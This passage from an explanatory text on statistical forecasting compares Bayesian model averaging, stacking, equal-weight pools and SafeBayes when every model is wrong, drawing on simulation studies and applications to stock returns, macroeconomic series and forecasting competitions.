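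The best pool of A and B gains 0.021 nats over A alone, so estimating its one free weight is worthwhile from about 24 observations. It gains only 0.0075 nats over equal weights, so estimating the weight beats equal weights only from about 66 observations. For point forecasts, estimating the weight adds about 1.02/n to the expected squared error, and equal weights are better up to about 80 observations. Most of the gain from combining A and B comes from using both models rather than from getting the weights exactly right.

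The loss from estimating the weights rises with the number of models. With 20 candidates and 200 observations, estimating 19 free weights would lose nearly 0.05 nats per forecast, about as much as the whole divergence of model A. Requiring the weights to be non-negative reduces this loss, because many of them are then zero in most samples. Qu and colleagues note that equal weights often do well because they avoid it. No theorem in this section shows that equal weights are optimal, and they can be poor when the list includes several bad models. But a forecaster with many similar models and a short record has good reason to start from equal weights and to move away from them only when past forecasts give clear evidence for doing so.

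## Simulation experiments

In a simulation experiment, researchers choose a true process, generate many data sets from it and apply the competing methods to each one. Because they know the true process, they can calculate every candidate's divergence exactly instead of estimating it from scores. They can also examine samples of 50 or 500 observations, where large-sample theorems may be a poor guide. Several of these experiments show that Bayesian model probabilities can be badly misleading at ordinary sample sizes when every candidate is wrong.

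### Posterior probabilities for equally wrong models

A puzzle in evolutionary biology prompted Yang and Zhu (2018) to write *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. Bayesian methods for inferring family trees of species from DNA often give a tree a probability near 100%, even when a different analysis of the same species gives a conflicting tree a probability just as high.

Posterior probabilities can be extreme even in an identical tie, although they do not concentrate on one model as they do in a distinct tie. Yang and Zhu generate data from N(0, 1) and compare two normal models with the same fixed variance, one with a negative mean and one with a positive mean. The best mean is zero in both. If the models have the right variance, the first model's probability is uniformly distributed between zero and one, so one of the two gets more than 99% in 2% of samples. If they assume a variance of 1/9,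 the score variance K is nine times the expected curvature J, and one model gets more than 99% in 44% of samples, according to Yang and Zhu's formula. If they assume a variance of 9, a probability above 99% practically never occurs.

Exact ties are rare, so near ties matter more in practice. Suppose a coin is fair and two models give heads probabilities of 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth by 0.0074 nats per toss, or 7.4 nats over 1,000 tosses. But Yang and Zhu find that the worse model gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of samples of that size. This happens in more than 1% of samples at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

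Another near tie in the paper has a gap of 0.066 nats per observation, close to the gap between models A and B in the two-lag example. The data again come from N(0, 1). One model fixes the variance at 3.33 and the other at 0.39, and each estimates the mean. The paper reports that with 100 observations the worse model gets more than 99% of the weight in 5% of samples, but this appears to be a mistake, because the stated priors and variances imply about 25%. For A and B, this happens in only about 2% of samples. The better model's average lead is similar in the two comparisons, but its standard deviation is about 16 nats here and 6 for A and B, because the difference in log density between a very wide and a very narrow model varies so much from one observation to the next.

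In the evolutionary tree experiments, each site in the aligned DNA sequences counts as one observation, and a model consists of a tree and assumptions about how DNA changes over time. Yang and Zhu simulated sites that evolve at different rates, then analysed them assuming the same rate for every site. In one experiment, four species split from a common ancestor all at once, so the three possible two-way branching trees were equally wrong. The three models were still distinct, because under the wrong rate assumption the best-fitting internal branch in each tree was slightly longer than zero. One of the trees received a probability above 99% in 8% of the shortest alignments and 97% of the longest.

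In another experiment, one tree was correct but had a very short internal branch. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated data sets in which the analysis strongly supported a wrong tree.

| Sites | True tree's probability below 1% | A wrong tree's probability above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Confident errors were about four times as common with 10,000 sites as with 1,000. The theorem that the best model is chosen given enough data is correct here, but a biologist with 10,000 sites would be worse off for relying on it.

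### What makes model probabilities overconfident

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derive how much the log Bayes factor, the difference between two models' log marginal likelihoods, varies from sample to sample. They compare two regressions with normal errors that assume the same known noise variance σ². The true noise variance is s². The variance of the log Bayes factor is

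(s²/σ²) × (d²/σ²) + ½ (s²/σ²)² × C

Here d² is the squared difference between the two models' best means, summed over all observations. C measures the flexibility that the models do not share, and is small for two regressions with a few predictors each. The formula does not include either model's distance from the truth, although models far from the truth can differ more from each other.

Suppose two models are equally close to the truth, both use the correct noise variance, and their best means typically differ by half a standard deviation of the noise. With 100 observations, d²/σ² is 25, so the log Bayes factor has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 5 nats. One model then gets a probability above 99% in about 36% of samples. With 400 observations, this rises to about 65%.

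If the models assume half the true noise variance, the standard deviation of the better model's lead doubles. If the models also have the same number of coefficients, the expected lead doubles too, so the forecaster picks the worse model no more often than with the correct variance, but is much more confident in each choice.

Oelrich and colleagues also checked two published applications by resampling the original data. One compares nine versions of the Smets-Wouters model, a standard model of the whole economy that many central banks start from. On the original data, one version had a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues then drew 1,000 new series by joining random blocks of the original. Some version had a probability above 0.99 in 35% of these series, and five different versions did so at least once.

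The other application uses brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to infer which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The published analysis gave one region a probability of 1.00, but some resampled groups conclusively supported another. The resampling shows that a probability of 0.99 or 1.00 greatly overstates how well the conclusion would hold up in new data. It can't show that the published choices were wrong, because nobody knows the truth in these applications.

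### Stacking against Bayesian model averaging

If no candidate is true, stacking should forecast better than Bayesian model averaging in large samples, because it chooses the weights that maximize the log score of the combined forecast. Yao and colleagues tested how soon this advantage appears. In their simplest experiment, the data come from N(3.4, 1), and the eight candidates are normal densities with variance 1 and means 1 through 8. The posterior concentrates on the candidate with mean 3, whose divergence from the true density is 0.08 nats. A pool that puts 60% of the weight on mean 3 and 40% on mean 4 has a divergence of about 0.011 nats.

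The samples ranged from 3 to 200 observations, with 500 repetitions. Stacking had the better average log score except in the very smallest samples. The authors also fixed the sample at 15 observations and added copies of the candidate with mean 4. The Bayesian average got worse with each copy, while the stacked forecast stayed the same.

Stacking with weights chosen by squared error predicted the mean about as well as the log-score version, but its densities were poor. Any weights that give the combined forecast the right mean minimise the squared error, even if they fall on the candidates with means 1 and 8 and make the forecast far too wide.

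The next experiment has 15 predictors, all of which affect the outcome, and 15 candidate regressions with one predictor each. It compared seven methods on samples of 5 to 200 observations, with 100 repetitions, each scored on 200 new outcomes. Stacking did best at nearly every sample size. Bayesian averaging beat choosing a single model in small samples, but lost this advantage as its weight moved to one candidate.

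This result deserves less weight than it might seem to. As the paper writes them, the candid
models have no intercept, although every predictor has a mean of 5. The stated coefficients then imply an error variance between 43 and 52 for each candidate, while always predicting the outcome's mean would give an error variance of 5. Few analysts would keep a set of models that all predict so much worse than a constant.

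When the candidates instead used the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, the largest model was correct. In large samples, almost every method put all its weight on that model. The exceptions were Bayesian averaging and choosing by marginal likelihood, and the authors attribute this to the priors on the coefficients. Stacking was unstable in extremely small samples, and its leave-one-out scores were unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter. This limits its use with short series and large models.

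Yao and colleagues also compared stacking with a full mixture model, which estimates the weights and the candidates' parameters together. The true model had three predictors, and each candidate had one. Stacking had the better log score at every sample size tested, from 4 to 50 observations, and at every level of correlation between the predictors. The mixture model took about 30 times as long to run.

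### A regression that misleads Bayesian averaging

In an experiment from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), the candidates are 51 nested regressions with 0 to 50 predictors. They all assume constant noise variance, but in the simulated data the variance changes between observations. A fair coin toss determines how each observation is generated. On heads, every predictor and the outcome are exactly zero, which the authors call an easy point. On tails, the predictors are independent N(0, 1) draws, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus noise with variance 1/20.

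The best density in any of the models uses only those four predictors, with their true coefficients of 0.1. Its variance is 1/40, the average of zero and 1/20. It has the smallest KL divergence and also the smallest expected squared error, so Bayesian averaging apparently has every reason to find it. (Strictly, every candidate's divergence is infinite, because the easy points have no noise at all, but the differences in expected log score are finite and rank the candidates as usual.)

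Over 30 runs, the posterior first moved toward models with far too many predictors. Up to 100 observations, its forecasts had on average about three times the squared error of the best density, and they understated that error. After that they slowly recovered. Raising the maximum number of predictors to 100 made recovery take much longer. In a comparison run where the noise really had a constant variance of 1/40, Bayesian averaging worked very well with either maximum. A single regression with all 50 predictors had the same problem as the average, so averaging over models is not the cause.

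### Why the Bayesian forecast goes wrong

The Bayesian forecast does badly on squared error because it does so well on the log score. Only about 50 of the 100 observations are not easy points, so a regression with 50 coefficients can fit nearly all of those 50 closely. Its estimated noise variance is then far too small. The narrower density raises the log score at the easy points, where the outcome is exactly zero and every regression forecasts a value close to zero. Halving the variance adds 0.35 nats at each easy point.

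At the other points, a narrow density with the wrong mean would normally be heavily penalised. But the posterior is spread over many coefficient values, which give different forecasts away from zero, and averaging these forecasts widens the combined density. The average is therefore narrow where the true noise is small and wide where it is large, which no single candidate can achieve. The spread of coefficient values lets the average mimic the unequal noise, but its mean is wrong.

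In one typical run, the total log score of the Bayesian forecast was more than 30 nats above that of the best single density by about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the chance of such a lead would be less than e⁻³⁰. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a log score also measures how far a code based on the forecast could compress the data. The Bayesian forecast is an average of densities, and this average is no longer close to any density in the models. The link between log score and squared error holds for each normal density separately, so it does not apply to the average.

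As the authors say, forecasters who care only about the log score therefore have nothing to correct. The problem affects those who want accurate means or the pseudo-true coefficients.

### The learning-rate repair

Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is the same method used to widen a posterior when its intervals are too narrow. Here it also changes the posterior mean, because it gives more weight to the prior, which favours small coefficients and small models. The sandwich corrections would not help, because they change the posterior's width but not its mean.

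The difficulty is choosing η. Choosing it by the log score of the averaged forecast gives a value close to 1, because ordinary Bayes already does well on that score. The paper's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. For each candidate η, it computes the posterior from the earlier observations, scores the next observation separately under each parameter value, and averages those log scores over the posterior. It then selects the η with the highest total.

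In the coin example, with equal weights on the models with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the averaged forecast scores −0.69 on every toss, while the average of the two models' scores is −0.92. Averaging the scores instead of the forecasts removes the gain from mixing, so a posterior can do well only if it puts most of its weight on parameter values that are good individually.

In the main experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in most runs with 100 observations. Its squared error fell from the start, and it soon settled on four predictors. It needed about twice as many observations as in the constant-noise experiment to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the observations carry almost no information. It was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the models were correct.

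Among other selection methods run on the same data, AIC with a small-sample correction chose models about as large as Bayes did, and recovered less well as the data grew. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right model, but no method matched SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations. Leave-one-out cross-validation chose a good η with squared error and a terrible one with the log score.

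The η that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the observations, even when the order means nothing. There is also little evidence that SafeBayes helps with real data. In a 2013 master's thesis, L. Jansen tried a related method on several real data sets, and ordinary Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. But that method was also uncompetitive in Grünwald and van Ommen's own simulation, so Jansen's results are a weak test of SafeBayes.

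### How this fits with the concentration theorems

These results are consistent with the theorems in which the posterior concentrates on the density with the smallest divergence, because those theorems describe the limit as the number of observations grows. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2013 theorem by Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker, which guarantees concentration if finitely many small neighbourhoods can cover the whole model. This condition holds for a list with at most 50 or 100 predictors, and the posterior did recover in both cases. A forecaster cannot use the theorem to work out whether recovery takes 100 observations or 100,000.

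With no limit on the number of predictors, the covering condition fails. The authors expect that the posterior would then never recover, because recovery took longer when they doubled the limit. This is a reasonable guess from two cases, but not a proof. Grünwald and John Langford proved such a failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem. If the models are correct, a different theorem guarantees concentration even with infinitely many predictors, so the expected failure depends on the wrong noise assumption.

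### Intervals around an averaged forecast

Qu and colleagues used simulation to check whether intervals around an averaged forecast contain the outcome as often as they should. To build an interval, the forecaster tries many possible values for the next outcome, adding each one to the data in turn as if it had occurred. The forecaster then re-estimates every model and the weights, and compares the value's absolute residual with those of the past observations. With 100 past observations and a 95% interval, a value stays in the interval if its absolute residual is no larger than the 96th smallest of the 101.

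The first experiment used 150 independent observations from a regression with infinitely many predictors and unequal noise variance. The forecaster averaged 16 models with 2 to 17 coefficients, all of them wrong. Coverage was close to the intended level for equal weights, regression weights, information-criterion weights, Mallows weights and jackknife weights.

When the order of the observations carries no information, the paper's theorem guarantees that a 95% interval covers the outcome between 95% and about 95.7% of the time at this sample size, however wrong the models are. The experiment therefore mainly reassures us that the method works as programmed. Estimating the weights on only 75 observations, to save computing time, made the intervals slightly longer.

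For time series the guarantee holds only in large samples, so simulation is more informative. The experiments imitated forecasting the equity premium (the return on shares above that on a safe asset) with many possible predictors, using parameter values estimated from real data. Coverage was close to the intended level with 100 observations and closer with 200.

Coverage can be good even when the weights are poor, because a poor forecast gets a wider interval. Coverage is also averaged over calm and volatile periods. The basic interval has about the same width at all times, so it may cover too often when markets are calm and not often enough when they are volatile. A second version adjusts the width to an estimate of current volatility. It gave noticeably wider intervals in the first experiment, where it required estimating more parameters, but not in the time series.

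### The choice of truth

Grünwald and van Ommen's results changed a great deal when they varied their design. Bayesian averaging performed much better when only a quarter of the observations were easy points. When the true coefficients were ten times as large, every method found the right model soon after 50 observations. With a wider prior that follows published guidelines, Bayesian averaging did well on the original data but failed badly again when three-quarters of the points were easy. They describe their main experiment as "very 'evilly chosen'" and expect an analyst who looked at the data to notice the problem. When they gave the easy points a little noise, which would be harder to spot, the same errors appeared on a smaller scale.

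An experiment like this proves that a method can fail and helps explain why. It can't show how often the method fails in practice, because that depends on how common such data are. Similarly, Yang and Zhu show what happens when trees are nearly tied, but biologists would need to know how many real trees are that close.

Qu and colleagues set their simulation parameters to estimates from real data, which makes the simulation more realistic, but the simulated series still contain only the features the researchers built in. Qu and colleagues' time-series theorem assumes a stationary process. If the relationship between the equity premium and its predictors changes every few years, good coverage in simulated stationary series is weak evidence of good coverage in the next decade of real data.

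## Forecasts of real data

Researchers don't know the true process behind share prices or inflation, so they can't calculate how far each model is from it, as they can in a simulation. They can still use the difference between two models' average log scores to estimate the difference between their KL divergences, provided that they score each forecast on an outcome that came after the data used to fit the model.

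Forecasters usually refit their models as new data arrive. The score difference then estimates how much the fitted models differ in expected divergence, including the effect of estimation error, rather than the gap Δ between their pseudo-true densities. That difference is more useful than Δ for choosing a forecast.

Log scores also give a lower limit, but no upper limit, on a model's divergence from the true density. No forecast has a higher expected log score than the true density, so if a pool's average log score is 0.1 nats higher than a model's, the model's divergence is at least 0.1 nats, apart from sampling error.

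### Noise in score comparisons

If the score differences at different dates are uncorrelated, the standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √n. For models A and B in the two-lag example, the standard deviation is about 0.61 nats and A's expected lead is 0.074 nats, so the lead reaches two standard errors only after about 270 observations, or 68 years of quarterly data. Models are often harder to tell apart on real series, because score differences can be correlated over time and a few extreme outcomes can account for much of the total.

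Krüger (2012), in *Jensen's Inequality and the Success of Linear Prediction Pools*, used simulation to see how often a standard test detects a real difference in forecast performance. He fitted five simple autoregressions to US monthly data starting in different decades and made one of them the true process. By construction, the true model forecasts better than an equally weighted pool of all five. For industrial production and unemployment, a test at the 5% level detected this advantage in an average of 9% of samples with the smaller number of forecasts and 14% with the larger. The rates were 18% and 38% for consumer price inflation, and 69% and 94% for the Treasury bill rate.

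The low rates are partly encouraging for pooling, because averaging loses little when the models are similar. But they also make an insignificant test result weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

### Six models of share returns

In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) compared six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 index. They fitted each model to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years, and scored 7,324 forecasts between December 1976 and December 2005.

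The Gaussian model treats returns as independent draws from one normal distribution. GARCH and EGARCH allow volatility to change from day to day but keep normal shocks. In EGARCH, a fall can also affect volatility differently from a rise of the same size. The t-GARCH model is GARCH with Student t shocks. In the stochastic volatility model (SV), volatility has random shocks of its own. The last model (HMNM) is a mixture of normal distributions that depends on hidden states of the market.

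| Model | Total log score | Weight in the best pool |
|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | −9,317.5 | 0.42 |
| HMNM | −9,336.6 | 0.26 |
| SV | −9,460.9 | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.4 | 0.32 |
| GARCH | −9,574.4 | 0 |
| Gaussian | −10,570.8 | 0 |

The t-GARCH model leads HMNM by 19.1 nats in total, or only 0.0026 nats a day, and the paper gives no standard error for the lead. If the daily score difference had a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the total would have a standard deviation of 17 nats, and the lead would be barely more than one standard error. If the totals were log marginal likelihoods, the same lead would mean odds of about 200 million to one in favour of t-GARCH.

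The best pool scored −9,264.8, which is 52.7 nats above t-GARCH, or 0.007 nats a day. Geweke and Amisano chose its weights with hindsight, using the whole period. When they re-estimated the weights each day from past scores alone, the total fell by only 3 nats. Equal weights on the same three models scored −9,265.6, slightly better than the daily estimates, though choosing those three models also required hindsight.

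### Why weak models earn weight

EGARCH scores 232 nats less than t-GARCH but gets almost a third of the weight, while SV scores 88 nats more than EGARCH and gets none. Extreme days probably explain much of this. A normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2% gives a 20% fall a log score of about −52. A Student t forecast with the same standard deviation and 6 degrees of freedom gives it about −13. A single crash can therefore lower the score of a model with normal shocks by about 39 nats relative to one with Student t shocks, even if the normal model forecasts well on most other days.

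A pool largely removes this problem. With a weight of 0.42 on t-GARCH, the pool's density is at least 0.42 times t-GARCH's, so its log score on any day can be at most 0.87 nats lower. EGARCH can then improve the pool on days when its density is higher than the other models'. SV seems to add little beyond t-GARCH. It gets no weight in a two-model pool with t-GARCH, but 29% in one with HMNM.

A model's weight also doesn't measure how much it contributes to the pool. If the forecaster removes one model and re-optimises the weights, the pool loses 31.3 nats without HMNM, 19.5 without EGARCH and 15.5 without t-GARCH. Among these three, the smaller a model's weight, the more the pool loses when it is removed. The best pair of models, HMNM and EGARCH, beats t-GARCH alone by 37 nats.

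Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* gives an artificial example with a more extreme contrast. The better of two models forecasts well most of the time but assigns a probability below 0.001 to a range of outcomes whose true probability is about 0.05. Over 100 observations, its expected log score is −269.1, compared with −307.5 for the other model. Bayesian model averaging gives the worse model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The best pool gives it a weight of 9%, which raises the expected score to −230.3, close to the −225.3 of the true density.

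### Three models of the US economy

In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) forecast seven quarterly US series one quarter ahead. The series are growth in consumption, investment, income and wages, along with hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. They scored the joint forecast density of all seven in each of the 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011.

The forecasts came from three models, one from each of three families common in central banks. In the dynamic factor model (DFM), three hidden factors drive the series. The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model (DSGE) is the Smets-Wouters model, whose equations come from economic theory. The vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each series from the last four values of all seven series. All three models are clearly wrong. In a calibration test for the federal funds rate, their test statistics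 were between 979 and 4,179, whereas a correct model would give about 8.

| Forecast | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFM | −540.7 | −438.0 | −105.2 | −1,083.9 |
| DSGE | −559.7 | −436.6 | −100.8 | −1,097.0 |
| VAR | −609.1 | −410.9 | −102.5 | −1,122.4 |
| Bayesian model averaging | −541.8 | −412.0 | −101.7 | −1,085.0 |
| Pool, weights re-estimated each quarter | −530.0 | −407.6 | −104.7 | −1,043.4 |
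| Pool, equal weights | −526.1 | −411.4 | −99.3 | −1,036.7 |

Bayesian averaging and the re-estimated pool start with equal weights in each column, so their figures for the three periods do not add up to the figure for the whole.

An equally weighted pool beat the best single model, the DFM, by 47.1 nats, or 0.26 nats a quarter. On a geometric average, the pool gave the realised outcomes a density 29% higher than the DFM did. The DFM's divergence from the truth is therefore probably at least about 0.26 nats a quarter. Bayesian averaging scored slightly worse than the DFM alone, because it put nearly all its weight on that model from the early 1970s. *Prediction with Misspecified Models* found a gain from equal weights of 0.30 nats a quarter over 179 quarters of similar data. The published version of the 2012 draft, Amisano and Geweke (2017), also recommends an equally weighted pool.

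The models differ most in the quarters that all of them predict poorly. In many of the 12 worst quarters one model, usually the DFM, did much better than the other two. The VAR did best in ordinary quarters. A single model's log score can fall below the best model's by any amount in a given quarter. The score of an equally weighted pool can fall at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, below it, because the pool's density is always at least a third of the best model's.

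These scores are for densities that average over the posterior of each model's parameters. When Amisano and Geweke used only the most probable parameter values, the models' scores fell by an average of 75 nats, more than the 64 nats that equal weighting gained over the average model. Allowing for parameter uncertainty makes little difference to a forecast from a small model like A, but the VAR has 231 parameters, and its score fell by 143 nats. The score of the DSGE model, which has 39 parameters, fell by 31 nats. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, however, the narrower densities based on the most probable values scored slightly better for both models.

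To imitate real-time forecasting, the authors fitted the models and weights for each forecast using only data from earlier quarters. But those data included revisions made up to February 2012, which forecasters did not have at the time. The authors doubt that using the original releases would change the main findings.

### Why equal weights can win

Simple averages often forecast better than combinations with estimated weights. Forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle", and *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series* (2021) mentions it in its review of earlier work. In the macroeconomic data, estimation error is enough to explain most of the difference.

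With hindsight, the best fixed weights for the whole period were 0.32 on the DFM, 0.30 on the DSGE model and 0.38 on the VAR. They would have gained only 0.14 nats over equal weights, so estimating the weights could bring almost no benefit. After n forecasts, estimation error should lose about 1/(2n) nats per free weight on the next forecast, which adds up to about 5.8 nats for two free weights over 184 quarters. The estimated weights actually fell 6.7 nats short of equal weights.

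Changing conditions also make past scores a poor guide to future weights. Each of the three models was best in one of the three periods. The VAR trailed the DFM by 68 nats before 1985, then led it by 27 nats over the next 23 years. The best weight on the VAR, again chosen with hindsight, rose from 0.13 in the first period to 0.89 in the second. This rise may reflect a change in the economy that moved the models' pseudo-true values, or just the VAR's better performance in calm quarters.

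Such changes hurt Bayesian averaging most, because its weights can't shift until new evidence outweighs the evidence from the first period. Resetting the weights to equal in 1985 and 2008 would have raised its total score from −1,085.0 to −1,055.4. Choosing those dates requires hindsight, and the score is still 19 nats below that of keeping the weights equal throughout.

Equal weights do worse when one model stays ahead for long enough. Between 1985 and 2007, re-estimated weights scored 3.8 nats higher than equal weights, and even the VAR alone scored 0.5 nats higher. Equal weights also depend on good candidate models. Amisano and Geweke note that their three models had "held their own in the marketplace of macroeconomic prediction", so forecasters had already used past performance to discard many worse ones. A single history of 184 quarters is also not enough to tell whether nearly equal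 weights are a lasting feature of these models or an accidental balance between very different periods.

### House prices and the equity premium

The two applications in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* have opposite results. Qu and colleagues first predicted the price per unit area of 414 homes in and around Taipei, sampled in 2012 and 2013. They averaged the 63 regressions that use at least one of six predictors, which include the age of the house and the distance to the nearest metro station. They predicted each home's price from the data on the other 413.

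The root mean squared error was 9.28 with equal weights and about 8.93 with every kind of estimated weight. With estimated weights, 70% of predictions were within 20% of the actual price, compared with 64% with equal weights. But the single regression with all six predictors had an error of 8.94, so estimating the weights mainly avoided the extra error from averaging in the small models.

The second application forecasts the monthly equity premium with 20 regressions, each using a different predictor. Each of the 100 forecasts is for the month after a 212-month window, with models and weights fitted to that window. The mean squared error was 0.0016 when the regressions were averaged with equal weights and 0.0019 or 0.0020 with estimated weights. A random-walk benchmark also had an error of 0.0016, so the equal-weight result does not show that the predictors were useful.

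Equal weighting tends to shrink the estimated effects of predictors, which can explain both results. In the housing application, each predictor appears in 32 of the 63 regressions. If the predictors were uncorrelated, equal weighting would keep about half of each one's estimated effect. In the equity application, each predictor appears in one of 20 regressions, so equal weighting would keep only a twentieth of its effect and the forecast would be close to a constant. This shrinkage improves forecasts when the estimated effects are mostly noise, as they may well be for the equity premium, and worsens them when the effects are real.

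Qu and colleagues attribute the equity result to uncertainty in estimating 19 free weights. This is surely part of the explanation, but estimating 20 regression weights from 212 months should raise the expected squared error by only about 9%, and the observed difference for regression weights is about 25%. Changing relationships between the premium and its predictors could account for the rest. So could chance, since 100 months is a short record and Qu and colleagues do not test the difference.

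The choice of weights mattered much less for the prediction intervals. In the equity application, the 95% intervals had an average width between 0.17 and 0.20 for all the methods and contained the outcome 94% to 96% of the time. A user who needs only an interval would have little reason to prefer one set of weights over another.

### Pools under other scores

Pools tend to avoid the very low densities that the log score penalises heavily. Krüger asked whether they still do well under the quadratic score and CRPS. He proved that under these rules too, a pool never scores worse than the weighted average of its members' scores, whatever the outcome. Beating that average is therefore no evidence that a pool suits the data, and a stricter test is whether it beats its best member.

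Under the log score, the pool's guaranteed advantage over its members' average score is larger when outcomes are extreme. For an equal pool of N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the advantage is 0.06 nats if the outcome is 0 and 3.65 nats if it is 5. Under CRPS, the same pool's advantage is 0.023 for every outcome.

Krüger then forecast US consumer prices, industrial production, the Treasury bill rate and unemployment from 1985 to 2011. For each series he used eight autoregressive models, which differed in their variables and in whether they used the last 7 or 14 years of data. With four series, three scores, and horizons of one, three and six months, there were 36 comparisons. The equally weighted pool beat all eight models in 18 of them and never came lower than fifth out of nine. Because the comparisons overlap heavily, these wins are weaker evidence than 18 wins in independent comparisons would be.

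Under the log score, no single model was significantly better than the pool in any of 96 comparisons. Under the quadratic score, several were significantly better for the Treasury bill rate. For that series and for inflation, the models fitted to 14 years of data were clearly worse than those fitted to 7, and the pool gave each group half the weight. The log score penalizes the weight on the worse group only mildly, because the pool's density is at least half the average density of the better group. Pooling still improves forecasts under the other scores, but by less, and removing bad models beforehand matters more.

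A calibration test can't show which forecast has the smallest divergence. Krüger cites a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that a linear pool of well-calibrated densities is generally too wide, as the pool of A and B was. In their simulated example, the pool still had a better average log score than any of the three competing forecasts, even though all three had the right spread.

### Forecasting competitions

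Studies of a few famous series can't show how a method usually performs. Forecasting competitions use hundreds or thousands of series and hold back the final values to judge the entries. In *Combining exponential smoothing forecasts using Akaike weights*, Kolassa (2011) used data from the M1 and M3 competitions and weighted exponential smoothing models by AIC, AIC with a small-sample correction, and BIC. These models forecast from averages that give recent values more weight, and they differ in how they treat trends and seasons.

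*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that the weighted forecasts were more accurate than those from the single model the same criterion selected. Many competition series are short, so the weights often remain spread over several models instead of concentrating on one. The advantage over selection should therefore shrink in long series unless the models are nearly tied.

Kolassa also found that neither weighted nor simple combinations consistently beat the other, and that simple combinations were sometimes worse than the single model chosen by an information criterion. The results support averaging models rather than selecting one more clearly than they support any particular weights.

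The M4 competition of 2018 had 100,000 series. One of the organisers' entries used AIC to choose an exponential smoothing model for each series, and it came fourth for prediction intervals, according to *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019). This is a good result for a simple method, but the ranking compares complete forecasting procedures, so it doesn't show how much AIC contributed.

Later work on the M4 data tests the selection rule more directly. *fETSmcs* (2022) describes a method that uses features of a series to choose an exponential smoothing model for it. At almost all horizons, its point forecasts were more accurate on average than those from AIC with the small-sample correction. Its prediction intervals were no better on average, possibly because the likelihood in AIC depends on the spread of the forecast density as well as its centre. *Model combinations through revised base-rates*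 (2021) compared BIC with choosing models by their accuracy on held-back data and found only small differences, with BIC slightly better overall.

Estimated weights can also work well when the forecaster learns them from many series at once. The second-placed entry in M4 trained a machine-learning model to predict good weights from 42 features of each series. Estimating weights adds much less error in this setting, because thousands of series share the same rule. *Weighted Ensemble of Statistical Models* (2018) describes another entry, which set its weights by past forecast accuracy. It reports that adding even weak models could improve the combination, as EGARCH did for share returns, but that the choice of models had a major and sometimes unexpected effect on accuracy.

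The M4 competition scored entries on point forecasts and 95% intervals, not log scores. The interval score adds the width of the interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it, and does not depend on the shape of the density within the interval. An entry can therefore win without having the smallest KL divergence. Averaging over many series makes the results much less noisy than those from a single history, but the results apply to a new series only if it resembles the ones in the competition.
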